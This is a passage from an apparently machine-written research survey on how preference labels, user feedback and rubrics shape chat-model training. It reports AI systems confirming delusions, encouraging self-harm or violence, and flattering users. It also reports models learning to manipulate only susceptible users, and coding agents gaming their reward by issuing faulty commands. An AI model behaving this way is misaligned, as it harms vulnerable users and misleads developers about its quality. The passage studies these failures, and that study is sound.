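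The usual form of preference label makes this worse. Both candidate replies follow the same history, and only the difference between their scores counts in training, so any credit or blame for earlier turns would be added to both scores and cancel out. However many of these labels a developer collects, they contain no information about whether the conversation should have reached this point. The chat model in Bai and colleagues' project also trained on one reply at a time, so a reply's effect on the user's later messages did not count towards its score.

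Annotators may notice the harm. Some replies are bad enough to reject on sight, and an annotator who reads the whole history may see where the session is heading and choose the reply that expresses doubt. But that takes foresight and enough time to read.

The alternative is to compare whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025) distinguishes *prefix preferences*, which compare two replies to the same history, from *chain-based preferences*, which compare two complete conversations that began with the same question. The second kind can record that one conversation left the user worse off. But to label one pair of sessions like the novelist's, an annotator would have to read six hundred messages, and the label still wouldn't show which messages caused the harm.

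Li and colleagues tried to avoid the cost by having AI models write the conversations, with one model playing the user and another the assistant. In one version of each conversation, the assistant followed altered instructions that made its replies worse at every turn. The researchers trained a reward model on about 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones, then used it to choose replies in new conversations. An AI judge preferred the results to those of a reward model trained only on ordinary pairs. However, the test conversations lasted only three turns, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, played the user and judged the outcome. The experiment shows that the method works on a small scale, but not whether the reward model would notice a slow change over a hundred turns.

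### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest study of such effects in real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude's consumer service, without people reading the transcripts. They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*. A user might come away with false beliefs (reality distortion), hand over moral judgements to the AI (value judgement distortion), or hand over personal decisions and actions (action distortion).

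Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About one conversation in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, than in those about software development, where it was below 1 per cent. Software made up about 40 per cent of use, so an average over all traffic hides much of the problem.

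The severe cases were often long conversations. In one group, Claude confirmed users' suspicions of stalking and surveillance over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, using phrases such as "smoking gun", while users took each confirmation as proof and added new conspirators. In most cases of reality distortion, the AI agreed with what the user already believed and rarely invented anything outright. This pattern is similar to the hypothetical example of the neighbour.

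The three kinds of distortion developed differently, and users rated them differently:

| Kind of distortion | Usual course of the conversation | Approval where there was potential for it | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Escalates | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Stays much the same | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Stays much the same, though many escalate | Above average | Well below average |

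The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who had sent a message Claude wrote for them sometimes came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me", which explains the low approval in the last row. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

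The ratings don't prove that users prefer to be misled, because each rating covers a whole conversation, only some users leave one, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical Claude. The pattern held within every subject area, so a tendency to rate personal conversations higher doesn't fully explain it.

The classifications have limits too. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the severity levels, and although more than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human rating, one level can separate moderate from severe. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, or see what they did afterwards. Signs that a reality distortion had taken hold appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, a figure the researchers consider a lower bound. The results come from one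 company's service, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

### Would the reward model have objected?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model directly. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus classified each reply as disempowering or not. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the reward model gave disempowering replies lower scores, it should have selected them less often as the number of candidates grew.

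The rate of disempowering replies hardly changed. The reward model pushed Claude neither towards them, as users' ratings might have done, nor away from them.

Some of the individual comparisons are debatable. In one, a user with a report due, who hasn't eaten by early afternoon, asks the AI to "just decide for me". The first reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The second gives nearly the same advice but says that the user knows best and asks what sounds doable. The reward model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap predicts that people would prefer the first about 73 per cent of the time, and many would probably agree with that preference. The researchers classify the first reply as supporting disempowerment. If much of the test set is like this, a reward model with no strong tendency to favour or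 avoid such replies may have been behaving sensibly. But the researchers chose this example to show the reward model preferring a disempowering reply, so it may not be typical. They also acknowledge that the grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason.

The prompts were synthetic and deliberately provocative, so they provide little evidence about ordinary use. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 by the formula given earlier, and reinforcement learning can go much further. Most importantly for long sessions, the test measured one reply at a time. A reward model that is neutral about each reply will not stop a user who keeps asking for agreement, and such users were common among the real cases of reality distortion.

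### Delusional chat logs

The most extreme sessions on record come from people who say that a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the complete logs of 19 such users, many obtained through a support group, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been very long. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

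An AI model labelled every message and found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2 per cent it presented itself as sentient. These figures are approximate because the labels matched the majority view of human checkers 78 per cent of the time.

On average, conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic replies may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may talk longer and get more romantic replies, but the logs don't contain enough information to distinguish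 these explanations.

The researchers checked the most dangerous messages by hand. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10 per cent. In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in 17 per cent of those cases and encouraged it in 33 per cent. (One passage in the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.)

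All 19 people had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often such things happen to users in general. They are useful for showing what a reward model would need to recognise. An annotator who sees a single reply calling someone's idea historic might take it for harmless enthusiasm, but these users received thousands of such messages.

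Researchers also can't tell from logs alone whether heavy use makes people worse off or whether people in difficulty use chatbots more, but they can find out with randomised trials. OpenAI and MIT researchers ran one in 2025 to study the emotional effects of using ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite two other trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' psychological health or well-being.

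### What developers changed

Moore and colleagues list several responses from developers. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would respond with more empathy, refer people to services such as crisis lines, and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. Anthropic added mental health restrictions to Claude. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, said it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Most of these measures intervene once a crisis is detected and may do little about the many agreeable replies that came before it.

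There is little evidence on whether they worked. About 12 per cent of the chats in Moore and colleagues' logs were with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. It was still sycophantic and took part in delusions, but there were too few chats to compare it fairly with GPT-4o. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the year. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much of this was due to new models and how much to changes in who used Claude, what they disclosed and who left ratings.

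*DelusionEval* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It gave current chatbots 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and compared the new replies with the originals. It found that chatbots in 2026 still behaved in ways associated with these spirals. The method is hard on the new models in one respect, because each continues a conversation that an older chatbot had already led astray, and might never have reached that point itself. But people move between models, and some of the users in Moore and colleagues' study pasted old messages into new conversations to bring back a chatbot's former personality.

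Developers could use such histories to test reward models as well as chatbots. They could have the reward model score two replies at the 5th, 50th and 200th message of a real conversation, one that agrees with the user's delusion and one that gently questions it. If the score gap shifted in favour of agreement as the history grew, session length would be affecting the reward model's judgement. If the reward model preferred agreement from the start, the labels would be the more likely cause.

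## Would feedback from the users themselves close the gap?

A developer could ask the novelist who received the three-hundredth reply whether it was any good. Users bring their own requests, so nobody has to invent them. They know what they meant, which an annotator can only guess, and they may find out whether the answer worked when they use it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case about Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, arguing that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share everyday users' priorities.

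The case for user feedback is stronger for some questions than for others. The pharmacist knows better than anyone what they meant by the tacrolimus question, but a patient who asks the same thing knows no more pharmacology than an annotator.

### The forms of user feedback

| Feedback | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or a heart | Approval or disapproval of one answer | The reason, and whether another answer would have been better |
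| Choice between two answers | A preference, much like an annotator's label | Whether the user read both answers |
| Edit | Which parts the user kept or changed | Errors the user didn't notice |
| Retry | That the user wanted another answer | Whether the first was bad or the user was curious |
| Follow-up message | Often a specific complaint or correction | The views of people who gave up |

Han and colleagues found that users gave a heart to only about one in 1,000 of the chatbot's messages. At that rate, a pharmacist who sent two questions a year would probably never leave one. Hearts were most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and people often used them to say goodbye. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from those conversations.

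Follow-up messages are far more plentiful, but estimates of how many contain feedback vary widely. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 of them from WildChat. It classed 82 per cent as having no clear feedback, 17 per cent as complaints or corrections and 1 per cent as praise. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in about nine in ten of the follow-up messages.

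Much of this difference probably comes from definitions, since Liu and colleagues counted it as negative feedback when a user rephrased a request or asked for something the answer left out. Many of their messages also came from a few long conversations. When they tested an automatic detector against their labels, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback.

### Which users choose carefully?

A choice between two answers is the form closest to an annotator's label, and ChatGPT occasionally asks users for one. But nobody pays users to read both answers, and a developer can't easily slip test questions in among their own requests. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones:

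1. For each request, the system shows one answer from a stronger model, A, and one from a weaker model, B, and records the user's choice.
2. Each user has an unknown attentiveness, η, from 0 (clicks at random) to 1 (always judges properly). The user picks A with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer A. The developer can estimate μ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs.
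3. An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It uses each person's record of choices to work out which values of η are likely for them, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.
4. The developer trains only on choices by users who are probably attentive.

Suppose μ is 0.74 and each user makes 50 choices. A user with an attentiveness of 0.98 will pick the stronger model about 37 times, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times, so the algorithm can estimate attentiveness from these counts without analyzing the answers.

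Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users. They used a reward model to generate the careful choices and made the careless ones at random. They then kept the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive, trained a chat model on those users' choices, and measured how often its answers beat the ones it gave before training.

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Trained on all users | Trained on users who seemed attentive | Trained on users known to be attentive |
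|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models were equally good, there was no difference in quality for the filter to detect. Across two sets of prompts and two assumptions about users, filtering added between 1 and 6 percentage points.

The simulated users differed in how carefully they chose, but not in what they knew or wanted. Real demanding users differ in all three, and the filter could mistake them for careless ones. Suppose model A is better on ordinary questions but has only a slight advantage on rare drug interactions, where μ is 0.55. A pharmacist who reads every word will pick A about 27 or 28 times out of 50, just like the user who mostly clicks at random, and the developer will discard both. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that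 μ is the same for everyone. Where μ varies, they suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, but a small group of specialists may not make enough choices for that.

### Voters in public arenas

Chatbot Arena, the best-known collection of side-by-side choices, gets its votes from people who are neither paid annotators nor quite ordinary users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among these voters, describes how the site works. Anyone can type a prompt for free and receive answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals which models wrote the answers and uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard.

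Arena voters write their own prompts, as users do, but many come to test the models and don't need the answer. Someone who asks about tacrolimus, for example, may not be asking about a real patient. Liu and colleagues found that arena conversations were shorter than those in WildChat and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

The rankings also have known distortions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best score. Luck alone would then raise their rank. If ten equally good variants have scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. The study also found that the arena showed closed models more often than open ones, which gave developers of closed models more data and encouraged them to fit their models to the arena's voters. In April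 2025, the arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that one Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Simon Willison, 2025).

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) showed that removing a well-chosen 0.003 per cent of the votes can change the order of the top models. It also cites research in which a few hundred fraudulent votes, out of 1.7 million, had a significant effect. Even honest voters respond to more than content. *compar:IA* (2026), a report on the French government's arena, warns that an answer's style and how quickly it appears may affect votes.

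*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. The arena's operators have tried to separate out harder questions. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced a ranking based only on complex and demanding prompts. In November 2025 the site added Arena Expert. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* says this category contains only the hardest prompts from expert users and distinguishes the top models better. LMArena now also has categories for occupations.

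Specialists seem to ask harder questions. In a comparison service run by Scale AI, Scale Labs rated 61.2 per cent of medical professionals' questions about their own field as highly difficult, and 50.7 per cent of legal professionals'. Sorting prompts by difficulty therefore reduces the difference in prompts, but it reduces the difference in judgement only if the people who wrote the hard prompts can also tell which answer is right. A person can copy a difficult exam question without being able to answer it.

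### Learning from the next message

Developers can learn from a complaint what was wrong with an answer, but a vote only shows that somebody preferred another one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use this information without a reward model. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The researchers show the chat model this reply and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. The superfluous words become less likely. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities, so it may answer correctly next time without the complaint.

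The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general instructions but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers kept only the last five messages of each conversation's history, so the novelist's earlier chapters would have been missing.

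Peng and colleagues instead turned follow-up messages into about 186,000 labels and trained a reward model on them. It scored 69.7 per cent on a test designed to catch models that favour style over accuracy, against 62.8 for the best of the eight conventional reward models they compared it with. On an older general test it scored 86.0, well below the leading model's 95.1. With the same amount of data, labels from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, which is some evidence that a broad range of users has advantages over a small team of annotators.

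The labels needed correcting, however, because users often objected when a model rightly refused a dangerous request. The researchers corrected only 572 such labels, about 0.3 per cent of the total. A small reward model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals then rose from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent, but its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests fell from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent.

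Liu and colleagues report the most discouraging result for demanding users. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that WildChat users had complained about, taking each complaint into account, and trained a small model called Vicuna on the rewrites. Vicuna's score on a set of short questions rose from 6.1 to 6.9 out of 10, but its score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training it instead on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests, without using complaints, raised the WildBench score to 28.7.

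Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which could hurt when a request already states everything the user wants. Skilled users often write requests like that. But both the student and the teacher were weak by current standards, and a better model might learn when not to guess.

### When approval hides a failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 laypeople receive the dangerous tacrolimus answer. One in ten notices the error, and a tenth of those people click thumbs-down. Of the 900 who don't notice, 2 per cent click thumbs-up. The answer gets 18 approvals and 10 complaints, so 64 per cent of its ratings are positive. If the readers were all pharmacists and nine in ten noticed the error, the same answer would get 2 approvals and 90 complaints. If only one reader in a hundred were a pharmacist, about 62 per cent of the ratings would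 still be positive.

A developer who compared ratings across groups could also draw the wrong conclusion, because people who push back will seem to have received worse answers. Potts and Sudhof's study of fluency has the same problem.

Users may also approve of an answer because it is harmful. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers won praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some people thanked the model for complying when it should have refused. Other users may value an answer that leaves them worse off. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have confirmed their false beliefs.

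### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the risk of relying on users' approval when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version, fully released by 25 April 2025, flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of each change.

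Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good. In an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

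By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The company has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers, and to let some volunteers try models early.

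The expert testers were OpenAI's own model designers, who had long experience of how its models should behave. Their unease is some evidence that a small, well-informed group judges better than a large sample of users, at least for faults that feel pleasant at first. User ratings may still help. OpenAI continues to consider a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong.

### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

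An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chat models on ratings from simulated users. In the conversations about personal problems, some of these users approved when the model supported a harmful plan. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and gave them harmful advice, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

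Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test results but did little to reduce the behaviour. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Williams and colleagues point out an advantage of paid annotators over users. A user's messages may reveal a great deal about the user, but a chat model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

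The experiment used only simulated users, some of whom the researchers designed to reward bad advice. It shows that training can produce this behaviour if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how often those conditions hold in a real product. Later reports from companies that trained on real users' reactions describe cruder problems, such as cheerfulness and needless goodbyes. The reports don't compare susceptible users with others, so the companies could have missed a targeted effect.

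### Training on live traffic

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's messages would receive a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tried two weightings in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
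| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model had learned that people leave hearts when they say goodbye, so it started saying goodbye, sometimes repeatedly. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, which makes hearts a particularly bad guide to the quality of medical answers.

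Meta was more cautious about using user feedback to train the invented characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in engagement breadth and 19.4 per cent in engagement depth. Paid annotators still supplied the main reward by judging how engaging replies in real conversations were. The team also predicted whether users would click thumbs-up or keep talking, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. It had found that people rarely click thumbs-up on a clarifying question, even a useful one, and often click it at the end of a conversation, when the model is being polite.

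Real traffic alone did not keep the reward models reliable. The reward model scored one version above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user traffic, yet that version's depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The reward models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on labels up to late September 2024 was 72.5 per cent accurate on that batch's comparisons of logged replies, but only 56 to 58 per cent accurate on the batches from October to December. A developer who matches the training prompts to those of users may therefore have to keep updating them.

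All these gains are increases in how much people talk to the characters. It is harder to tell whether people benefit, and the long sessions that Moore and colleagues studied would have scored very well on engagement.

Coding tools have a better signal, because programmers can soon see whether a suggestion is of any use. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

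0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25 per cent. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit to users was fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole programs, and can release a retrained version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. The new version was also 10.3 per cent faster, which may itself have pleased users.

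Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded cases with faulty commands, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the reward. At Meta, by contrast, training on hearts made the chatbot ask fewer questions, so the effect of user feedback depends heavily on how a developer converts it into a score.

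Most of Composer's users respond within an hour. Cursor expects that as agents take on longer jobs, feedback will arrive less often but be clearer, because people will be judging finished work. The pharmacist's blood test on day 9 would be feedback of this kind, but it reaches the developer only if the pharmacist comes back and mentions it.

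## Does the gap still matter when AI models write the labels?

Much of today's training uses automated judgments instead of annotators' or users' choices. An AI model can compare answers using principles the developer wrote, or grade them against a checklist written by professionals. For code and mathematics, a program can check the result. If crowdworkers no longer decide which answer is better, their age, nationality or education should matter less.

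AI judges may also do the job better. A current model is far more likely than most crowdworkers to know that Paxlovid raises tacrolimus levels. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that models can even be better than human annotators at estimating what a group of people would think. An older annotator asked how young people would take the slang word "slay" may think only of the few they know, or apply their own norms and read the word as violent. A model has learned from the writing of many more people, at least for common groups. Hospital pharmacists who consult chatbots are not a common group, so this advantage may shrink for demanding users.

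### What developers disclose

Recent documents support part of the objection. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's training and testing, Anthropic says that the later stages of training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a public statement of principles. But Anthropic also says that paid workers still do "preference selection". Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, a phrase that could cover choices by people or by models.

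These documents show that human choices still play some part, but not how large a part. *Behold Mythos!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Chalkidis found that all the developers in the 2025 survey wanted helpful, harmless and truthful models, but that they seldom explained who had chosen these aims or how to rank them when they conflict. An AI judge needs such a ranking whenever a request is difficult.

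### Automatic checks

A script can compare the chat model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on the code it writes for a programming task. In the simplest version, a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the reward doesn't depend on who the annotators would have been.

Developers still have to decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they may also care about style, consistency or length, and a correctness check doesn't determine how much those should count. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that a pass or fail on the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. Someone also has to choose the tests, and Wen and colleagues found that easy ones can reward faulty programs.

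### From a checklist to a number

Most requests have no such test. For these, developers can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. One example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications, so the reference answer is to start with about 150.

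The rubric has seven criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about likely mistakes 0.9. In one version of their method, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose one answer works out the 780 mEq correctly, calls the acidosis severe and recommends giving the whole amount. A second answer, only one line long, recommends giving about 150 mEq because faster correction would be risky.

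| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | One-line answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met | – |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | – | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | – | met |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | met | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | met | – |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of acidity) | 0.3 | met | – |
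| Doesn't overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | – | met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer gets a slightly higher reward, but only from a lenient judge. In full, the criteria on the calculation and the base deficit also mention caution, and a judge who insisted on caution would cut the dangerous answer's reward to 0.32.

The outcome therefore depends on who wrote the criteria, who set their weights and how strictly the judge applies them. Here, GPT-4o wrote the rubric from the reference answer, and the researchers chose the weights. A physician might have given the dose much more weight.

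### HealthBench

The best-known rubrics written by professionals belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties spent 11 months writing its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each answer meets.

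The physicians' expertise reduces the difference in judgement, but most of the conversations did not come from users. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI produced them through synthetic generation and people deliberately testing the models. Rare questions from hospital pharmacists may therefore be missing from HealthBench too. A later version, *HealthBench Professional*, is closer to real demand because physicians wrote its conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians. At least three physicians wrote and reviewed each rubric.

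OpenAI also asked physicians whether particular answers met 34 shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing about 0.5.

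Other AI graders have done similarly well. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.698 on the same judgements, while physicians scored 0.672. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) summarises results from MedHELM, a broader collection of medical tests, in which a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect).

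This is good evidence that an AI judge can stand in for a typical physician on criteria physicians have written, but weaker evidence that the judge is right, because the judge and the physician may make the same mistakes. The choice of judge also affects the scores. Gemma 4 was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on the shared ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28 per cent of cases when the request was ambiguous or lacked context, but in only about 13 per cent when the medicine itself was uncertain, the same as when nothing was uncertain. Better judges can't remove the disagreement that comes from missing context, though it explained only a small part of the overall variation in disagreement.

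### Are the professionals' criteria right?

If clinical guidelines are the standard, most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional are correct. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used an AI model to compare the 985 criteria with published guidelines, which supported 881 of them (89 per cent) and contradicted 28. A developer who trained on those 28 would reward the same mistakes whenever a similar question came up.

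The weights in a rubric are harder to check. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians assigned points without making clear why one criterion ranked above another, and proposes generating rubrics directly from guidelines.

Long rubrics may also favour thorough answers over useful ones. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria for each case. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that their answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A strict AI grader judged that eleven leading models met between 40 and 52 per cent of the criteria. The two results aren't directly comparable because the graders differed, but they suggest that practising physicians leave out much of what a rubric rewards. The two-line tacrolimus schedule might score badly on such a rubric, even though the pharmacist could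 use it at once.

Rubrics like these also take a long time to write. One case for ClinConsensus took a physician 8 to 16 hours, so developers look for ways to reuse or automate the work. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced HealthBench's thousands of criteria with a reusable set that two experts checked over several weeks, so far fewer people decide what counts as a good answer.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the source of a rubric matters by training a small model on different kinds and scoring it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

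| What the training reward used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An AI judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| An AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by an AI model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by an AI model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Experts may therefore contribute as much by supplying or approving one good answer as by writing a whole rubric. The weights mattered less than in the bicarbonate example, since removing them in a separate comparison changed the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. However, the main experiments used the same AI judge in training and testing, so the trained models may have learned some of that judge's preferences as well as how to give better medical answers.

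### When an AI judge departs from its principles

A developer can also write general principles and have an AI model choose the answer that fits them better. This costs much less than writing a rubric for every request, but the model has to decide how much weight to give each principle.

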